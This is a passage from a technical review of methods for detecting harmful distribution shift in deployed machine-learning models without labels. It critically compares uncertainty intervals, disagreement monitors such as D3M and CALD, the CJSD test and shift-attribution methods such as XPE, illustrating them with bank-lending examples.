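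Walchatwar and colleagues altered only the inputs in this dataset, so the original measured outcomes presumably stayed. Mougan and Nielsen rejected this kind of manual shift. It is a fair model of a faulty radio sensor but a poor one of a vehicle entering an area with a weaker signal.

Walchatwar and colleagues also applied SHAP to the predicted variance and found that the explanations changed along with the uncertainty. This doesn't show that explanations would give a separate warning, because a case's Shapley values add up to the difference between its predicted variance and the average (the efficiency property), so at least one of them must change whenever that difference does. The workshop's call for papers invited exploratory and unfinished work, so the results may also be preliminary.

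### Prediction intervals beyond the training range

A broader test by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measures whether intervals are wide enough after a shift. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels:

- a random split, with no shift
- a soft shift, in which the new data lean towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlap the training data
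- a hard shift, which on five datasets puts all the new data beyond the training range, such as concrete more than 28 days old, and on the other two changes the conditions, with a new engine fault or the arrival of winter

Every method is meant to produce intervals with 95% coverage. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for seven of the methods, with widths and errors as shares of the outcome's range. The last column is calculated from these averages on the assumption that errors are normally distributed around zero, in which case a 95% interval would need to be 3.92 times as wide as the root-mean-square error.

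| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft | Coverage, hard | Width, hard | Error, hard | Width as a share of what is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 | 68% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 | 80% |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.229 | 35% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 | 29% |
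| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 | 36% |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.180 | 31% |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 21% |

The last column is crude because the datasets differ so much, but it shows the scale of the problem. The models' average errors were only 4% to 6% of the outcome's range without a shift, so the shifts increased them several-fold, and the intervals didn't widen enough to match.

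Split conformal prediction cannot widen its intervals when a model's errors rise. It measures a finished model's errors on held-out training data and makes every interval wide enough to cover 95% of them. The width is the same for every case, so its correlation with the error is zero by construction. NGBoost and quantile forests use trees to estimate the noise in the outcome, and these estimates also become constant beyond the last split.

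Lawal and colleagues trained models on simulated buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%. The heating load at 40% glazing averages 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two of the tree-based methods predict 22.8, the value they learned at 25%, and no tree-based method's prediction intervals cover more than 4% of the true values. A deep ensemble follows the trend and predicts 24.5.

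Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals tend to be wider where its errors are larger. The rank correlation between interval width and absolute error has a median of 0.65 across datasets, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for two tree-based quantile methods. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the intervals might restore some of the lost coverage, but they didn't test this. The correlation is also calculated within the shifted data, so a high value doesn't guarantee that uncertainty rises between unshifted and shifted batches, which is the comparison a monitor has to make.

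A Gaussian process predicts an outcome from its similarity to training cases, and its intervals widen as that similarity falls. The kernel, the formula for similarity, determines how fast they widen. On a dataset of ship turbines, the default kernel produced intervals twice as wide as the outcome's entire range, which covered every true value but were too wide to be useful. Kernels chosen on the training data reduced coverage from 100% to 80% on the turbine data but raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data. Across the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on held-out training data was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvement under hard shift.

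Weighted conformal prediction, one of the 12 methods, can abstain from giving an interval. It gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one, and it abstains when the new case has more than 5% of the total weight. With equal weights, 19 held-out cases are enough to avoid this. On the five datasets with data beyond the training range, it abstained on an average of 98% of cases.

The abstention rate also depends on how many held-out cases there are, which makes it a less reliable alarm than it looks. Under a soft shift of the same strength, the method abstained on 76% of cases in a small dataset of yacht hulls and on none in two large datasets. Even with no shift, it abstained on 31% of the yacht cases. It also abstained on 95% of cases from a power plant in hot weather, where the typical model's error had grown only 1.4-fold.

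Average coverage can hide failures in part of the data. Under soft shift, the deep ensemble covered 91% of cases overall but 81% in its worst subgroup. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this with synthetic data in which one tenth of the new cases become harder to classify. A method could reach a 90% coverage target by covering all the other cases and none of these, so the paper reports coverage for hard and easy cases separately. One baseline retrains the model on labelled new data. With few labels, it produced about as many candidate classes for hard cases as for easy ones, so its uncertainty didn't distinguish the two.

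The air-quality data from Lawal and colleagues contain a shift that is barely visible in the inputs. They trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from low-cost sensor readings taken before December, then tested them on the following winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any single input. But the typical model's error doubled, because cold weather and ageing sensors changed the relation between the readings and the gas. The Gaussian process's intervals contained between 69% and 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. It had been one of the better methods beyond the training range, but here most of the new readings resembled the old ones, which gave it little basis for widening its intervals.

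## Can a monitor without labels tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

The air-quality models failed even though their inputs had hardly left the familiar range. A more extreme version of that case shows why no monitor can always detect harm without labels.

### Identical data, different outcomes

Suppose a bank gets the same mix of applicants this year as last year. They might default as often as before, or a recession might add 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of default. Until the outcomes arrive, the bank has the same application forms and predictions in both cases, so any calculation on them gives the same result. If a monitor raises a false alarm 5% of the time in a normal year, it also detects the recession 5% of the time. No calculation on this data can raise the detection rate without raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount.

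The problem remains when the inputs change. For any batch of new inputs, one possible labelling rule would make all of a classifier's predictions right and another would make them all wrong. Using a label-free monitor to classify a shift as harmless therefore requires an assumption about the labelling rule.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tests this argument on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. Its four label-free monitors tracked the features, the predicted scores, the model's confidence, and the entropy of its predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes). When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and default, all four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before in every time window. This result was guaranteed because neither the features nor the predictions depend on the altered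 labels, so the experiment is more a check of the code than a discovery. Solozobov calls it a "structural verification".

### Which assumptions help?

The usual assumption is pure covariate shift, which rules out the recession and lets the bank judge the model by its record on similar past applicants.

However, knowing that a shift is a pure covariate shift is not enough to tell whether it is harmful when the training data contain almost no similar applicants. In the bank example, 70-year-olds have always defaulted at a rate of 9%, but the model predicts 4%. Suppose instead that they had always defaulted at 4%. Neither world has a concept shift, and the training data are almost the same in both because they contain almost no 70-year-olds. When half of the applicants are suddenly 70, the shift is harmful in the first world and harmless in the second, and the bank can't tell which world it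 is in.

So a monitor also needs either overlap between the old and new inputs or an assumption about the shape of the true relation. Disagreement-based monitors take the latter route. Let $H$ be a set of classifiers that all fit the old data well, and suppose that one of them is the true labelling rule. Then the error rate of the deployed classifier $f$ on new data satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(f)\;\le\;\max_{h\in H}\;P_{\text{new}}\bigl(h(X)\neq f(X)\bigr).$$

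If every rival in $H$ agrees with $f$ on the new inputs, $f$ must be right about them, so low disagreement is evidence that the shift is harmless. High disagreement shows only that $f$ may be making errors, because a rival that disagrees with $f$ can itself be wrong.

How well disagreement distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones depends heavily on $H$. In the three-feature test, the refitted models all shared the same error because $H$ contained only straight lines. If the rivals can also use the square of each feature, the best-fitting rival differs from the deployed line by about 2.5 after the harmful shift in $X_1$ but typically by only about 0.06 after the harmless shift in $X_2$, so disagreement separates the two shifts very well in this case.

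But adding more rival models can spoil the result. A rival that follows the line within the training range and levels off at the edge of that range fits the old data as well as the line does. After the shift in $X_2$, it differs from the line by about 0.4, although the line is still correct.

### Detectron and D3M

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) fine-tunes copies of a classifier to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it on the new batch, according to *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025). Training the copies to do both is hard if the new rows resemble the old ones, so Detectron raises an alarm when it is easy.

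With the bank's data, a copy can't reverse its decisions on 40-year-olds without contradicting thousands of old cases. It can reverse its decisions on 70-year-olds while contradicting almost none, whether their true default rate is 4% or 9%. The resulting alarm is useful because it shows that nobody has tested the model on such applicants, but it doesn't show that the shift is harmful.

Detectron needs the training data and a new round of fine-tuning for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper method called D3M, which needs neither:

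1. Train a network whose last layer gives each class a normal distribution of scores, where an ordinary network would give a single score. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. Take a batch of held-out old rows. For each row, draw $K$ sets of scores at random, turn them into probabilities, soften these towards equality, and draw a class from each set.
3. For each of the $K$ draws, compute the share of rows whose drawn class differs from the deployed model's prediction, and keep the largest share.
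4. Repeat this on many old batches to get a reference list.
5. Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if its largest share is at or above, say, the 90th percentile of the list.

D3M's published formulas make the draws for different rows independent, so a draw does not represent a single alternative model with its own decision boundary. The expected disagreement on a row is one minus the softened probability of the predicted class. D3M therefore comes close to monitoring average confidence, and it should fail to raise an alarm when a model is confidently wrong.

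Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three harmful shifts, with batches of 10, 20 and 50 rows and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The heart-disease data come from several hospitals. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 rows.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
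| Deep ensemble | 13%, 64% | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the strongest evidence for disagreement-based monitoring. With 50 images, the classifier two-sample test raised fewer alarms than expected by chance, while D3M detected the shift 74% of the time. The new photographs look much like the old ones but are harder to classify, and the methods based on the model's predictions detected the difference.

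All three shifts are harmful, so a monitor that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score. Nguyen and colleagues kept D3M's false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data, which rules out such a monitor but doesn't show how D3M responds to harmless shifts.

They also describe D3M as noisier than the other methods. With 20 heart patients, D3M's detection rate was 25% with a spread of 28 points, while Detectron's was 57% with a spread of 5 points. This comparison is probably unfair to D3M, because the spreads seem to be different statistics. The other methods' spreads match the standard error of a proportion over 100 trials, which is 5 points for a rate of 57%. D3M's spread appears to be the standard deviation over ten runs, which would make its standard error about 9 points.

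Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless and a harmful shift in hospital records. For the harmless shift, they trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. For the harmful shift, they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually added other age groups to the new data. Accuracy fell clearly, and every method detected the change. D3M's low alarm rate on the later admissions is encouraging because the other methods did detect a change there. But the two shifts were not matched in size, so D3M may have succeeded partly because it is insensitive to small changes.

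### Predicting where the model errs

Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use labels from before deployment in a different way. As Solozobov summarises it, their method trains an error estimator and uses its estimates in place of the true errors on new data. A monitor can then raise an alarm when the estimated error rises and ignore shifts that leave it unchanged.

The three-feature test shows why this is attractive. On old data, the squared error is larger at the extremes of $X_1$ and has no relation to $X_2$ or $X_3$. Suppose the estimator is a decision tree with at least 50 rows in each final group. After the five-deviation shift in $X_1$, nearly all the new rows fall into the tree's outermost group, for which it predicts a squared error of about 0.7. That is about a tenth of the true value, 7.4, but about six times the normal value of 0.12, which is enough to raise an alarm. After a shift in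 $X_2$ or $X_3$, the estimate stays at about 0.12, and the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

In this test, an error estimator beats the bootstrap, the input tests and the Shapley values. It succeeds because the training data already contain a mild form of the problem, but they contain no similar evidence about 70-year-olds or a recession.

### How CALD works

Rival models are harder to build for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. These models receive the labelled training rows as part of their input and predict new rows in a single pass, so an analyst has no training run to repeat. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes a disagreement monitor for them called CALD. It briefly adjusts only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores.

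CALD needs a small set of labelled old rows, the anchor, and a batch of unlabelled rows to test. The anchor loss is the usual penalty for giving the true label a low probability:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i}-\log q(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The disagreement loss rewards the model for abandoning its own original predictions $\hat y_j$ on the test batch. With $C$ classes,

$$L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y_j}-\log q(c\mid x_j).$$

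CALD minimises the sum of the two losses for 50 steps and records the final anchor loss, $\lambda$. An unusually low $\lambda$ triggers an alarm.

A low anchor loss is the bad sign because it suggests that the test customers' internal features differ from the anchor customers'. Suppose the model gave an 80% probability of repaying to one anchor customer, who did repay, and to one test customer. If both have the same internal features, the decoder must give them the same probability. The anchor loss pushes that probability up with a force of 0.2, while the disagreement loss pushes it down with a force of 0.8. The probability settles at 50%, and the anchor loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69. If their features are unrelated, the decoder can change one prediction without affecting the other, so the anchor loss falls towards zero.

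CALD's signal depends on whether the new rows occupy a separate region of the model's internal features and on the model's confidence, but not on the test customer's true outcome. For example, the downward push would be only 0.5 if the model had given a probability of 50%. Lower confidence is somewhat associated with error, but the model may make no errors in a separate region.

CALD sets its alarm threshold by repeating the procedure on $K$ batches of old data, resetting the decoder each time. It raises an alarm when the new batch's $\lambda$ falls below the 5% quantile of the $K$ values from old data. If nothing has shifted, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ values. With the paper's 50 calibration batches, the threshold in the proof is the third-smallest value. The probability of a false alarm is then the probability that the new value is among the lowest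 three of the 51, which is 3/51, or 5.9%. The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes all settings in advance.

The guarantee on detection is much weaker. *When to Trust a PFN* proves that $\lambda$ falls on average when the shift is extreme, but the condition required for the proof failed on all ten datasets where the paper estimated it. Direct measurements support the mechanism better, since the two losses conflicted less on shifted batches than on unshifted ones in nine of the ten datasets, as the proof assumes.

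### Rotation and translation

The paper's synthetic test uses two-dimensional, normally distributed data and two types of shift. Rotating the class boundary is harmful, while moving the inputs along the boundary is harmless because no point changes sides. The paper matches the size of the two shifts in feature space.

CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1.0 as the rotation increased and accuracy fell. It stayed near chance for a harmless move of 0.7 standard deviations, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms.

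For the small move, CALD has an advantage over a KS test on the inputs. Moving a normal feature by 0.7 standard deviations gives a KS statistic of 0.27, and the alarm threshold for a batch of 128 rows against a large reference sample is only about 0.12. But CALD does respond to the larger moves, which are equally harmless. The paper concludes that the statistic distinguishes harm from novelty only when the harmless shift is small.

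The rotation must have moved the points as well as the labelling rule, since changing the rule alone would leave the inputs the same and the AUROC at 0.5. Suppose each class is a round cluster centred 2 standard deviations from the boundary, and the two clusters rotate around their midpoint. The model's accuracy falls from 98% to 50% after a quarter turn and to 2% after a half turn. The half turn swaps the clusters, so if the classes are equally common, the unlabelled points look the same as at the start. A monitor without labels could therefore detect the quarter turn perfectly and still miss the half turn.

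A second test used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. CALD's AUROC rose with the share of photographs whose background doesn't match the bird. As with the unseen groups in the census data, any monitor that responds to the added group at all will tend to pass this kind of test.

### Fourteen real shifts

The main experiment uses 14 datasets. Seven are tables, and seven are made from the internal features of image or text models. *When to Trust a PFN* counts a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points, which is the margin of error when comparing two accuracies measured on 1,280 rows each.

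The next table compares CALD with three of the paper's 15 baselines. "Confidence" is the average probability of the predicted class. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new rows lie from the training data in the model's internal features, after allowing for variation that all classes share. MMD compares the whole distributions. All the methods use a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. The table shows the percentage of harmlessly shifted batches on which each monitor correctly raised no alarm, and the percentage of harmful shifts it detected.

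| Shift | Accuracy drop, points | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence | Relative Mahalanobis | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless: correct silence** | | | | | | |
| Adult income | −9.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 59 | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 | 92 | 87 | 78 | 87 | 66 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 0 | 76 | 55 | 92 | 0 |
| Folktables income | 3.1 | 98 | 42 | 53 | 72 | 0 |
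| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| CelebA | 4.5 | 27 | 97 | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| *Average* | | 47 | 57 | 45 | 61 | 17 |
| **Harmful: detection** | | | | | | |
| CivilComments | 7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 51 | 91 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 | 40 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 67 | 68 |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 | 47 | 100 |
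| PACS | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype | 83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Average* | | 77 | 95 | 95 | 65 | 94 |

MMD detects nearly all the harmful shifts, but it also raises alarms on most of the harmless ones. CALD with TabICL raises fewer alarms on harmless shifts without losing detections. The paper often reports the better of the two CALD versions for each dataset. This makes the results look stronger than an operator could expect, because the operator can't know in advance which version will be better.

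Confidence compares better with CALD than the paper's discussion suggests. It detects as many harmful shifts as the better CALD version, and its lower average on harmless shifts comes entirely from Adult income. Without that dataset, confidence stays silent on harmless shifts 52% of the time on average, and CALD with TabICL 50%. Adult is also unusual because the model is 9.4 points more accurate on the new data. If the model's confidence rose as well, a test that responded only to falling confidence would have stayed silent there too.

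Diabetes and Bank are CALD's clearest failures. In the Diabetes data, the original patients are emergency admissions and the new ones are planned admissions. The model is slightly more accurate on the new patients, yet CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of the batches. It did the same on at least 98% of the Bank batches, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just within the limit. If the limit were 4 points, the alarms on Bank would be correct, and TabICL's lack of alarms on CelebA would be a failure.

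### Learning rates chosen with the answer in view

The learning rate sets how far CALD adjusts the decoder at each step. It was chosen separately for each dataset and model by comparing the anchor loss on old batches with the loss on batches known to be shifted. A rate was kept only if the shifted batches had the lower loss fairly consistently over the last 20 steps. If the larger rates failed, the fallback was 0.0001.

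An operator can't do this, because the shifted data don't exist when the operator sets up the monitor. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover the procedure either, according to the paper itself.

The effect on the table may be large. Four of the 28 combinations of dataset and model ended up with the very small rate: Adult with both models, Folktables with TabPFN, and CelebA with TabICL. All four have harmless shifts, and they account for CALD's four highest silence rates, between 97% and 100%. CALD's silence rate averaged only 33% on the other ten combinations with harmless shifts.

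Much of CALD's apparent tolerance of harmless shifts therefore comes from cases where the selection rule found no rate at which the detector worked as intended. The paper reports that a fixed rate gives similar average detection performance and keeps false alarms on unshifted data close to the guaranteed limit. However, an average over all shifts could hide the loss of these four results.

### Harm depends on where the model errs

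The Diabetes data also show that a stronger signal from CALD doesn't mean more harm. With TabPFN, the final anchor loss was 0.35 lower on the shifted batches than on the old ones. On Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, the gap was only 0.07 with TabPFN and 0.18 with TabICL.

A short result in the paper, Lemma A.12, explains how this can happen. Let $r(x,y)$ be the density of a case in the new data divided by its density in the old data, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Provided that every new kind of case already occurred in the old data, the drop in accuracy is

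$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[(r-1)\,\ell\bigr].$$

Where the model is right, $\ell$ is zero, so changes in the frequency of those cases add nothing to the sum. But CALD responds to changes anywhere in the population, including the part the model handles well.

Suppose the bank classifies applicants as likely to default or not, and they fall into three groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Overall error rate |
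|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate within the group | 5% | 5% | 50% | |
| Share in the old data | 45% | 45% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Share after a harmless shift | 85% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Share after a harmful shift | 5% | 45% | 50% | 27.5% |

Both shifts move 40% of the population from one group to another. A monitor that measures only the size of the change gives them the same score, although one leaves the error rate unchanged and the other almost triples it.

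*When to Trust a PFN* takes the lemma to mean that no monitor of the model's internal features can match harm perfectly. That is right for monitors that ignore where the errors are, but the lemma doesn't rule out label-free monitoring as a whole. Under covariate shift, $r$ depends only on the inputs, and an analyst can estimate it with a classifier trained to tell old rows from new ones. The old labels show where the model errs, and multiplying those errors by $r$ gives an estimate of the harm. In the table, for example, the bank needs only the old error rates and the new group shares to compute 27.5%. Leest and colleagues' estimates for the music service relied on the same kind of weighting, and the failed database join made those estimates misleading because it broke the assumption of covariate shift.

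The weighting also needs the old and new data to overlap, as the lemma's condition states. If the old data contain five 70-year-olds and the new data contain thousands, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the model did on those five people.

The paper suggests adding a signal that follows accuracy more closely. This signal is the model's average probability for the true label on the anchor minus its average confidence on the new batch. The monitor raises an alarm only if both this difference and the original CALD signal are large. For a well-calibrated model, the difference would be close to the true drop in accuracy. But Ovadia and colleagues found that models calibrated on ordinary data are often poorly calibrated after a shift, so the extra signal is least reliable when the bank most needs it. It can reduce alarms on harmless shifts, but it can't detect a harmful shift that CALD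 misses.

### What labels add

With labels for some new cases, the bank can measure harm directly by counting errors. Labels can also show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If it has, the old labels are out of date. Otherwise, the old labelled data are still valid, and the bank may only need more cases from the groups that have grown.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, gives a simple way to test this, called CJSD. It pools equal numbers of old and new rows and trains two classifiers to guess which period a row comes from. One classifier uses only the inputs $X$, and the other uses the inputs and the label $Y$. If $Z$ is the period and CE is the average log-loss on held-out rows, then

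$$D = \text{CE}(Z\mid X)-\text{CE}(Z\mid X,Y).$$

If applicants with the same features default as often as before, $D$ is zero however much the inputs have changed, because the label adds no information about which period a case came from. If the inputs have not changed and they fully determine the label in each period, $D/\ln 2$ equals the share of cases whose label has changed.

In one test on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, Oda swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the data. Input monitors registered exactly zero because the inputs had not changed, while CJSD detected the change at nine standard errors. CJSD also separated concept shift from covariate shift with an AUROC of 1.0 across 202 pairs of datasets with artificial shifts. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did equally well, but it became unreliable at 64 or more input dimensions in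 a separate test.

The artificial changes were large, and real ones may be harder to detect. On image labels from human annotators, CJSD detected random errors that Oda added to 10% of the labels, but it found no difference between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones. The recession in the bank example would also be hard to detect. For an applicant whose risk rises from 10% to 15%, $D$ is only about 0.003, compared with about 0.15 for a Covertype-sized change if the inputs determined the label. Even a simple comparison of default rates needs about 680 labelled applicants from each period to detect that rise four times out of five.

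A weak classifier can also make CJSD misleading. If the classifier that uses only the inputs misses part of a covariate shift, the label may provide information about the missed part, and $D$ is then positive even though the relation hasn't changed. Oda built such a case, in which logistic regression produced a false signal of 0.024 that disappeared with boosted trees.

When the inputs alone identify the period almost perfectly, $D$ must be close to zero whatever the labels are. If all the old applicants are under 65 and all the new ones are 70, the bank has no matching applicants whose default rates it could compare. Oda treats a low $D$ in that situation as inconclusive.

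Labels usually arrive a few at a time, and the bank would like to check them as they arrive without adding to the risk of a false alarm at every check. Conformal test martingales are designed for this. Each newly labelled case is ranked by how badly the model predicted it compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, so betting on them makes no profit on average. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that bad ranks will be common. For example, it could multiply its money by 1.5 after a rank in the worse half and by 0.5 after any other. Without a shift, the probability that its money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however long it runs. Twelve cases in a row from the worse half would take it past 100.

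An ordinary martingale of this kind also responds to harmless changes in the mix of easy and hard cases. Prinster and colleagues (2025) therefore use weights to adjust for changes in the inputs. According to Solozobov, their weighted version adapts to mild covariate shifts, raises alarms on harmful shifts, and identifies the harmful ones as either concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts.

The bank might not have to wait a full year to start such a test. A customer can miss three payments within three months, so by April the bank can compare the share of January's borrowers already in default with the share of the previous January's borrowers who had defaulted by that April. This comparison would respond to a recession while the inputs and predictions still looked normal, but it would miss changes that affect only later defaults.

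## Can these methods name the features responsible?

When an alarm is justified, the bank needs to know which features are responsible. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that retraining does not repair a defective sensor. The same is true of a faulty field on an application form. Several methods therefore try to estimate how much each feature contributes to a shift or to the damage it does.

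### Moved, used or to blame

An analyst asking which feature is responsible may want to know which features shifted, which ones changed the predictions, or which ones caused the errors. Suppose that in the same year, the bank's card colours get new codes, everyone's debt share rises by 0.2, and half of the applicants are now 70. The model's formula is right about debt, but 70-year-olds default 5 percentage points more often than it predicts.

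| | Card colour | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS statistic (colour codes in alphabetical order) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Change in average prediction, points | 0 | +4 | −3 |
| Contribution to the gap between predicted and actual defaults, points | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Card colour changed most, debt moved the predictions most, and age caused all of the error. An analyst who investigated the features in order of their KS ranking would therefore start with card colour, the only one that affected neither the predictions nor the error.

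A feature can cause errors even when the model doesn't use it. Suppose the outcome is $X^2$ plus noise, and $X$ is spread evenly around zero in the training data. The best straight line through these data is flat, so a linear model gives $X$ no weight. If $X$ then moves up by 1.58, the average outcome rises by 2.5 but the predictions don't change. All of the new error comes from $X$, but its Shapley value is zero before and after the shift, and no other explanation of the model's predictions can be used to identify it either.

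### The house-price experiment

Mougan and Nielsen tested their attribution method on a popular dataset of house sales. They used living area and basement area, two of the features most correlated with price, and added a third feature of random noise. They trained a neural network on these data and shifted all three features by five standard deviations. As in the three-feature test, they then used SHAP to explain a second model that predicted the Doubt uncertainty, this time built from gradient-boosted trees.

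KS and PSI flagged all three features. SHAP gave large values to the two areas and a small one to the noise, which Mougan and Nielsen consider correct. They describe the SHAP values as each feature's contribution to the drop in the network's performance.

The experiment couldn't measure that drop, in total or for each feature, because nobody knows what a house with such an enormous basement would sell for. It used correlation with the price as a proxy for the true cause. But a shift in a correlated feature can be harmless, like $X_2$ in the three-feature test, and a shift in an uncorrelated feature can cause all the harm, as in the flat-line example.

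The SHAP values may also miss part of the rise in uncertainty. As the method is described, the second model learns only from the shifted rows. SHAP values explain only how a row differs from the average, which here would also come from shifted rows. The rise in uncertainty that every row shares would be part of that average, so SHAP would not assign it to any feature. The values would explain why predictions are more uncertain for one shifted house than for another.

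If the second model instead learned from the original and shifted rows together, as in the three-feature test, the attributions have the same weakness as in that test. All three features shifted at once, so chance differences could determine which one is credited with the jump in uncertainty. The second model predicted the uncertainty well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 on held-out rows, but this doesn't show which feature was responsible. Shifting one feature at a time would have avoided this ambiguity.

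### Dividing an estimated loss

Decker and colleagues try to answer the question about errors directly. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), works without labels for the new data:

1. Match the new rows to old rows so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is called optimal transport.
2. Assume that each new row has the same label as its old partner.
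3. Build hybrid rows that take some features from the new row and the rest from its partner, and compute the model's loss on each.
4. Divide the difference in loss between the new row and its partner among the features with Shapley values.

For a set of features $K$, the quantity that goes into the Shapley formula is

$$v(K)=L\bigl(f(x^{\text{new}}_K,\;x^{\text{old}}_{\text{rest}}),\;y^{\text{old}}\bigr).$$

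The loss estimate relies on the assumption that the shift changes the inputs but not the labels. Decker and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, the estimate is off by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the probability of any label differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between a row and its shifted version. They argue that the assumption suits hardware faults and other data-quality problems.

It doesn't suit a real change in the population. Moving one feature at a time in the three-feature test, with large samples, XPE would give:

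| Feature moved by five standard deviations | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rise in mean squared error, outcomes recomputed | 7.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise that XPE would attribute to the feature | 10.0 | 2.5 | about 0 |

Unlike KS, XPE correctly finds that the unused feature is not responsible. But it identifies $X_2$ as responsible, because it assumes that the outcome stays the same when the prediction rises. If a recording error had caused the shift, the old outcomes would still be correct, and so would XPE's figures. An analyst can therefore rely on XPE's answer only if they already know what kind of shift occurred.

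To test XPE, Decker and colleagues corrupted images in eight ways that imitate dirty lenses, stray light and similar faults. They then restored chosen pixels from the clean originals and measured how much of the model's performance came back. Their main score, Shift-Faithfulness, is the correlation between that recovery and the total attribution of the restored pixels. XPE scored between 0.25 and 0.82 across four image datasets. Neither of two baselines scored above 0.32. One compares the Shapley values of the matched images, and the other takes the Shapley values of whichever pixels a KS test flags. This is good evidence that the change in a feature's Shapley value is a poor measure of how much that feature's shift harms performance. However, the test favours XPE, because corrupting an image doesn't change its label, as XPE assumes.

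A stricter test is to remove the 5% of pixels with the highest attributions, retrain the model, and measure how much of the damage remains. For XPE, 20% remained on images of clothing and 37% on handwritten digits, but 96% remained on chest X-rays.

The results on tabular data are much weaker. In four tabular datasets, Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one random column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and correlated XPE's attribution to that column with the actual change in loss for each row. Seven of the eight correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and the other was 0.43. With 500 test rows, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.08, so if each figure comes from a single run, most are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations are probably low partly because three quarters of the rows hadn't changed, so their loss hadn't changed either, but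 XPE still compared each of them with a different old row and attributed some loss to the column.

A variant called XPPE replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's prediction, so it needs no assumed labels. It did better than XPE on several of the tables, with correlations of up to 0.42, but worse on nearly all the images.

Decker and colleagues also tested a model of spoken digits trained only on men. As the share of women in the new recordings rose, XPE and XPPE gave higher attributions to the frequency bands in which men's and women's voices typically differ, while the baselines' attributions did not change. This result is plausible, but the right answer again came from known differences between voices rather than from the model itself. Nobody tested whether restoring those frequencies would remove the errors.

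### Explaining the average prediction

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the model's average prediction to the sizes of subgroups defined by the splits of a decision tree, rather than to whole features.

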